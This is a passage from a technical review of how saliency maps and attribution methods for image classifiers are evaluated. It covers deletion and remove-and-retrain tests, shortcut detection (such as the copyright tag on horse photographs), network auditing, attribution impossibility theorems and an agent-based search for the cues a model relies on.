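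The coarse grid of a network's last layer probably explains much of the trouble with small findings, as it did for Grad-CAM on the small objects in CLEVR-XAI. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that combining the last layer with finer ones starts to help when the target covers fewer than about four cells. In their tests, combining layers added 21 points to the Pointing Game score for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. For brain tumours, their method scored 71 per cent higher on this measure than HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell.

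When a condition spreads across both lungs, a network may need only part of the affected area to recognise it. A faithful map would then cover only that part and overlap poorly with an outline of the whole area.

AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a report for radiologists on the 2022 study, adds that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. The maps are therefore likely to be least reliable when the model is unsure, which is probably when a doctor would most want to check the evidence.

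Saporta's group released its outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize, which researchers still use. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses them to compare the built-in map of a newer chest X-ray classifier with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM maps of a standard network. The 223,414 training X-rays had labels but no outlines, so neither network was taught where a radiologist would draw them.

### A bad map or a different reason

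Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to recognise the tube instead of the trapped air. A faithful map would then get a low score, because much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also mention cues with no clear location, such as low lung volumes or the look of a picture from a portable machine, which suggest the patient is in hospital.

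Good overlap is also ambiguous. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a map may cover a lesion because of how the image is structured or was prepared, even if the model used other evidence. Deletion and insertion tests don't require an outline of the lesion.

### Removing parts of a breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues applied these tests to a model that classifies an MRI scan of one breast as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They used 1,022 scans and set aside 116 of them for testing. An MRI scan is a stack of slices. The model processes each slice with a pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, and combines the results with a second transformer. It classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. This modest accuracy does not invalidate the tests, because a map should show what a model used even when the model is wrong.

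They compared seven methods, most of which combine attention weights or activations with gradients. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with a single brightness value: extremely dark, extremely bright, or the darkest in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch from the transformer's attention so no other token could use it.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods; a lower value is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both weight attention by the gradient of a class score, but only Gradient Attention Rollout chains the attention through the layers.

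| Order of removal | Extremely dark | Extremely bright | Darkest in scan | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With extremely dark patches, the maps did hardly any better than a random order. The patches' value was ten standard deviations below the average, outside the range of the test scans. A few such patches probably disrupt the model wherever they are, so it matters little which ones a map selects. Attention masking separated the maps from the random order most clearly. It also leaves the remaining brightness values unchanged, which is why Poolpol and colleagues prefer it. However, a model trained on complete scans may still behave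 oddly when most of the patches are missing.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes a patch, but their results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, and both always rank above Grad-SAM and HiResCAM. The choice of replacement affects whether the methods appear to work at all much more than it affects their ranking.

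The size of the removed region is another choice, which the study names as a pitfall but does not vary. It recorded confidence after removing each additional 5 per cent of the patches. If a lesion fills 1 per cent of the scan, the first step can remove it along with four times as much other tissue. The test then can't distinguish a map that ranks the lesion first from one that ranks it anywhere in the top 5 per cent.

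Researchers also have to decide whether to track the score of the class the model predicted or that of the correct class. In this study, the two classes would differ for 43 per cent of the test scans. Suppose the model classifies a malignant tumour as benign, and a map correctly shows the evidence for "benign". Removing that evidence lowers the "benign" score but may raise the "malignant" score. If it does, a researcher tracking the "malignant" score would conclude that a faithful map was bad.

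Maps that ignore the class have a related disadvantage. The last layer's attention gives the same map for all three answers, and it scored 0.407 with attention masking. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Gradient Attention Rollout's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409 and Grad-CAM's from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of their lead may come from making a separate map for each answer. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, which may account for some of the change.

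The class "no lesion" raises the same difficulty as SMERF's missing box. The example maps for a scan without a lesion varied widely between methods, and the two best-scoring methods produced noticeably different maps.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar look of damaged pictures affects a deletion test. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network had failed largely because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

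Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture and trains a new network from scratch. If the attribution method is good, the new network should be inaccurate. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

Sixt and colleagues cite this stricter test. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse on it than a random map, and none of them beat an edge detector. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than the random map. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

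But ROAR tests a new network, which may use different evidence. An artificial example from the same paper shows the difference, though Hooker and colleagues draw another lesson from it. Each case has 16 inputs:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The correct answer is whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 inputs depend on z. The disturbance η affects all 16 inputs through the weights d, and ε is separate noise for each input. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 inputs first, which they consider the worst possible order. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but when they retrained the model, its accuracy did not fall until they began removing the four informative inputs.

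They count the early fall as an error in the older test. Yet a linear model can use the 12 inputs to cancel the disturbance in the other four, like the suppressor variables that Gjølbye and colleagues describe. Removing the 12 then takes away something the original model relied on. ROAR does not detect this reliance, because a retrained model can learn to cancel the disturbance with the four remaining inputs. ROAR measures how much information about the answer is left in the data, which may differ from what the original model used.

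Duplicate evidence causes the same difficulty. If both the trapped air and the chest tube reveal a pneumothorax, a new network trained on scans without the air can use the tube instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even if the original network used only the air. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the duplicates are removed, so they test several levels of removal.

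*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures what matters to a model's overall accuracy, not to any one prediction. ROAR can therefore help a hospital choose an attribution method, but it can't confirm that the map of a particular patient's scan is correct.

### Holes that reveal the answer

ROAR has another weakness, which would be especially serious for spatial relations. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR replaces the object with a plain patch. The new network can then give the correct answer from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a bad score.

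Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example and show that ordinary photographs have the same problem. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the shapes of the removed regions. With regions selected by a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full pictures.

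Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

The weights add up to 1. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise, so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. The filled pictures are close enough to normal ones that Rong and colleagues skipped retraining, which reduced the time for one attribution method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

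They checked the consistency of the results by ranking eight methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.58 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining matter much less. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it raised the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84.

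This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.58 still leaves much disagreement. Some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Averaging neighbours also has limits for medical scans. If a map highlights only the centre of a lesion, the filling will be based on the rest of the lesion and may partly restore it. Filling a large hole produces a smooth area that doesn't look like real tissue.

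### Blurring a map to improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests, ROAR and ROAD, favour blurry maps. Blurring a finished map uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Replacing each score in the map with the highest one nearby had nearly the same effect.

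The reason is that the shape of the removed area affects accuracy. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate with the scattered pixels missing and 28 per cent with the rectangle missing. Scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that show almost the same thing, while a rectangle can remove a bird's entire head. Both patterns were chosen without using the network, so a method can score well just by highlighting large, connected areas.

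This may partly explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did well in ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides similar evidence from CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better there than the paper's own sharper method, InputIBA, which caught up once its maps were smoothed. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

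The rankings therefore depend partly on what replaces the removed pixels. On the breast MRI scans, the same two methods led with every type of replacement. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues compared four versions of Integrated Gradients by removing the most relevant pixels first and retraining. The smoothed version came last when they filled the gaps with a fixed colour and first when they filled them using neighbouring pixels. A large lead under several kinds of removal is reasonable evidence for a method, but a narrow lead in one test is weak evidence, particularly if the winning maps are also the blurriest.

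### Do maps help clinicians?

The evidence on this is limited and mixed. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024) cites a study in which ten of 13 physicians (77 per cent) diagnosed tuberculosis more accurately with visual explanations than without them. Part of the gain may have come from seeing the model's answer, if the physicians did not have it when they worked without the explanations.

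Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which clinicians who saw a saliency map along with the model's prediction did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

Clinicians often view the maps more favourably. Arun and colleagues mention a survey in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, and Poolpol and colleagues mention radiologists who found attention maps useful. These opinions show that the maps are plausible, but a plausible map may make a wrong prediction more convincing. Harvard Medical School warns that clinicians may place too much trust in a tool whose reasoning they can't see.

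Some clinics already use saliency maps to check the output of chest X-ray software, according to AuntMinnie. Saporta's group urges care in using the maps to validate individual decisions. The 2026 breast MRI study did not test clinicians, and it leaves the connection between faithfulness scores and clinical usefulness to future work. A useful trial would give some doctors the model's answer alone and others the answer with a map. It would include enough scans on which the model is wrong to show whether the map helps doctors notice the errors.

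## Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

A radiologist who suspects that a network recognises a pneumothorax by the chest tube can check whether its saliency maps highlight the tube. Often, though, the person inspecting a network doesn't know what shortcut it uses, or whether it uses one. A shortcut is an unintended cue in the training data that the network relies on instead of the relevant features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates such shortcuts with the behaviour of the horse Clever Hans.

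### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

In the best-known success of saliency maps, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the edge patterns in the whole picture and in seven parts of it, then adds up the weighted evidence. The two seemed equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the older model.

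The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's maps mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

The maps only suggested the shortcut, and editing the pictures confirmed it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they don't depend on the attribution method.

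The tag was also unusually easy to find because it was legible, always in much the same place, and obviously unrelated to horses. The maps also highlighted the hurdles in the show-jumping pictures, which are harder to judge. Someone who opened only a few maps could still have missed the tag, because four out of five horse pictures don't have one.

To examine a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank all the LRP maps for a class to the same size and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. They call this spectral relevance analysis. For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones.

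The same analysis found that the neural network, which had seemed sound, was using a shortcut. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled out the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, so a person can look at a map and miss the evidence of a shortcut in it.

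### Planting a shortcut without telling the inspector

The horse pictures don't show how often inspectors miss a shortcut, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the pictures contain. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted their own shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays), they added a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

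They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag added | answer was another class without it)

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

The table gives results for the hand X-rays, using SSIM to compare maps. The masks mark only the tag or only the blurred area.

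| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged picture: shortcut network and mask | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged picture: normal network and mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Picture without tag: shortcut network and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred picture: shortcut network and mask | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
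| Picture without blur: shortcut network and normal network | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

If the picture contains the tag and the inspector knows to look for it, the maps do highlight it. But the maps of normal networks highlight it almost as much, even though adding the tag rarely changes their answers. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. So when a map highlights the tag, there is reason to edit the picture and see whether the network's answer changes before rejecting the network.

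The third row of the table represents an inspector who has only ordinary pictures. A high similarity means that nothing in the maps looks unusual. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the shortcut in this situation, and this is convincing for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity is below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. Their maps differ between the two networks, but they can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Maps from two normal networks with different starting weights might also differ this much, but the study does not report that comparison.

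Blur is harder to detect even when it is in the picture. It is located in the background, but it is a loss of detail rather than an object that a map could outline. Gradient maps tend to follow edges, and blurring removes edges, so the low scores may partly reflect how poorly these maps match a large, smooth mask. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the appendix lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

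The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects pictures with, for example, a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other pictures. The classifier gives a direction for the concept, and the user measures how the class score changes as the activations move in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, was less reliable for blur, and gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. If nobody tested for the tag, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal it. A variant that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples.

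### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures, or only the classifier's predictions. Only some of them knew that there might be a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

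| What participants saw | Normal, not warned | Shortcut, not warned | Normal, warned | Shortcut, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group to reject the classifier with the shortcut was the one that had a warning and saw TCAV explanations. Participants without a warning still gave it a lower median rating if they saw any kind of explanation (3) than if they saw only predictions (4), and these differences were statistically significant. SmoothGrad seems to have made people somewhat doubtful without giving them enough reason to reject the classifier. The medians are rough, though, since participants who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the shortcut classifier higher than the normal one.

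### Evidence that a program can find in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information might be in the maps even if people can't see it. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without. The shortcut was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or faint noise over the whole picture. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of network a saliency map came from, and tested it on maps from 60 networks not used in its training.

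The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for the square, 83 per cent for the stripe and 72 per cent for the noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also worked on pictures without the shortcut. For example, it was right 86 per cent of the time on pictures from the affected class that did not contain the noise. Diffuse shortcuts therefore leave traces in saliency maps, including maps of pictures without the shortcut.

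Cardozo and colleagues also found a serious weakness in the SSIM comparisons. They constructed ideal maps, which highlighted exactly the right area, and random ones. The ideal maps scored 1.000 for similarity to the mask and the random maps scored 0.965, so a high score may mean very little.

However, the classifier had an advantage that a real inspector lacks, because it learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they had that particular shortcut. The classifier may not have needed a name for the shortcut, but its designers had to know what it was in order to plant it. The experiment shows that the maps contain useful information, but not how to extract it when the shortcut is unknown.

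### Auditing abnormal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tried a method that needs no examples of the problem. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how far a suspect network's maps were from theirs:

A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

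They used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, as the distance. They averaged A over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

The 24 suspects included ten that were strongly abnormal, for instance because of adversarial training or heavy noise in the training pictures. Most of these were noticeably less accurate than normal. The other 14 had subtler problems:

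- Six had a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes the network give wrong answers.
- Four had learned from photographs with the number of the correct class printed in the corner of some or all of them.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.
- Three had never seen any pictures of one class, such as backpacks.

The table shows how many of them each method detected. A caricature is a computer-generated picture that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

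| Method | Strongly abnormal (of 10) | Backdoor (of 6) | Class number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing class (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods worked best on strongly abnormal networks, but a drop in accuracy would already have exposed most of these. No method was best for all the subtle problems, so an inspector who doesn't know the type of problem can't know which method to choose. Integrated Gradients detected every network trained with class numbers but only one with a backdoor, and caricatures did the opposite.

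Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they treat failures as strong evidence against a method and successes as only weak evidence for it. In practice, normal networks also differ in their design and training settings, which would make an abnormal one harder to pick out. But the missing class was not an easy case, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a random sample of 50 photographs will usually include none from the missing one. The maps would then have to reveal the gap using pictures of other things.

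They therefore ran another test with 40 ordinary pictures and 40 that should trigger the abnormal behaviour, and measured how often a triggering picture had a higher A than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For backdoors, all four attribution methods scored between 94 and 100 per cent. Integrated Gradients had missed five of the six backdoored networks on ordinary photographs, but it almost always gave a higher A to a picture that contained the trigger. The difficulty is having such a picture, as it was with the hospital tag.

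Having the right picture was not always enough. For missing classes, the attribution methods scored between 40 and 81 per cent, and only Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM exceeded 70, both for the same breed of dog. On class numbers, Integrated Gradients scored 77 to 85 per cent when at most half of the training pictures had numbers, but 42 per cent when all did. A network trained only on photographs with numbers probably behaves strangely on those without them too, which leaves less difference to detect.

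### Different behaviour with the same score

Some of these failures may come from weak methods or poor measures. But *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods also has a limit that no improvement within that family can remove.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, and linear if the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, meaning that a model's behavior close to the picture barely restricts its behavior further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. For such methods and models, using the scores to infer how the model behaves near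 the picture can be no better than random guessing.

Two functions of a single input x show why:

f(x) = x, h(x) = 3x − 2x²

Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But the slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of h is 3 − 4x, which is −1 at x = 1. If x increases slightly, f rises and h falls. Suppose someone sees the score of 1 and guesses "rising" with probability p. The guess is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for h, so

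P(correct for f) + P(correct for h) = p + (1 − p) = 1

A coin toss gives the same total, ½ + ½. If a model adds up a separate function of each pixel, we can work out each pixel's score by itself, so the example extends to whole pictures.

The theorem also applies to shortcuts, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a copyright tag. If the model's output were x − x², where x is the darkness of the tag, the output would be 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, and the tag's score at x = 1 would be 0. But fading the tag to half strength would raise the output to 0.25.

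In these examples, the score correctly gives the difference between the actual input and the baseline. If the baseline is a picture without the tag, a score of 1 correctly measures the effect of removing the tag for both f and h. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the discovery of the horse tag. It applies when a user draws conclusions from this score about other changes, such as making the tag a little darker.

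The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient does distinguish f from h, but it misses what an input contributed once the output has levelled off, as with min(x, 1). Which score is useful depends on which change to the input the user wants to know about.

Running the model more than once avoids the problem. At x = 1.01, f gives 1.01 and h gives about 0.99, so one extra run distinguishes them. This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits what one can learn from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing it directly this way. The drawback is that the number of runs grows with the number of pixels and changes to be tested, although a question about one tag needs only a few runs per picture.

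Real networks may not be the worst case. The worst case requires the function h to rise above 1 and come back down between the baseline and the picture, and a trained network may seldom do this for the features that people care about. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that trained networks may have extra structure that makes the scores more informative. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee, but experiments are still needed to find out how often the scores mislead on a particular kind of network. The drop in performance on SMERF's multi-object rules suggests that trained networks can be difficult cases too.

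### Ranking features that occur together

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, which concerns features that are correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking of features by importance:

- It is faithful to a model if a feature with a higher score in that model always ranks higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the class, for example after retraining with a different random seed.
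- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

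The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Lean. It rests almost entirely on the assumption that correlated features swap places, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues derive the swapping for several kinds of model, but for neural networks only if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominate. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings. They also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that a method can't be both complete and linear, since Integrated Gradients is both.

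Suppose that every horse picture in a dataset had a tag. One training run might produce a network with a score of 0.7 for the tag and 0.3 for the horse, and another run the reverse. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many trained models, which gives 0.5 for each, and accepting the tie. The average is a sensible summary of what such training tends to produce, but an inspector who has to approve the first network needs to know that it relies mainly on the tag, and can give up stability across training runs to find out. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from finding a shortcut in a single model, but a clean result for one training run may not hold for the next. Maps that change when someone adds a little noise to the picture are a separate problem.

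### Querying the model directly

Repeated evaluation works well for a known question, but someone has to think of the question first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this job to a language model that can also process images. The agent looks at the pictures that score highest for a class, proposes a cue that the model being tested might rely on, then generates new pictures or edits existing ones to test it. For example, it can check whether the colour of a suit matters by changing the colour and recording the new score.

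When the agent reaches a conclusion, the system generates two sets of pictures of the object, one with the supposed cue and one without it. If the two sets' scores are too close, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. But the highest-scoring pictures in the check were those in which a child was interacting with the bear, so the setting was probably not the real cue. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

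To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models that rely on known cues. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the cue, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the object's score when the cue is missing. The 18 types of cue include colour, material, background and the apparent gender of the person in the picture. The agent became more accurate with each round of checking and outperformed versions without the check. The agent also found cues in widely used models. A CLIP image encoder recognised teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

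This approach has two advantages over a saliency map. It names the cue in a sentence and tests it by changing the picture and running the model. It also doesn't require the cue to have a particular location in the image, so it could test for blur or for the position of one object relative to another.

It does not fully solve the problem of unknown shortcuts, because the agent can only confirm cues it proposes, and it might never propose the padding around an aeroplane. Generated pictures can also differ in more ways than intended. A prompt that adds a classroom may also add desks, children and different lighting, and a model that responds to any of these will appear to rely on classrooms. The benchmark's shortcuts may be easier to find than real ones, because a separate detector switches each planted cue on and off cleanly, whereas a trained network can mix a cue with everything else it has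 learned. For spatial relations, the image generator must also arrange the objects correctly, which the generators Wang and colleagues tested often failed to do.
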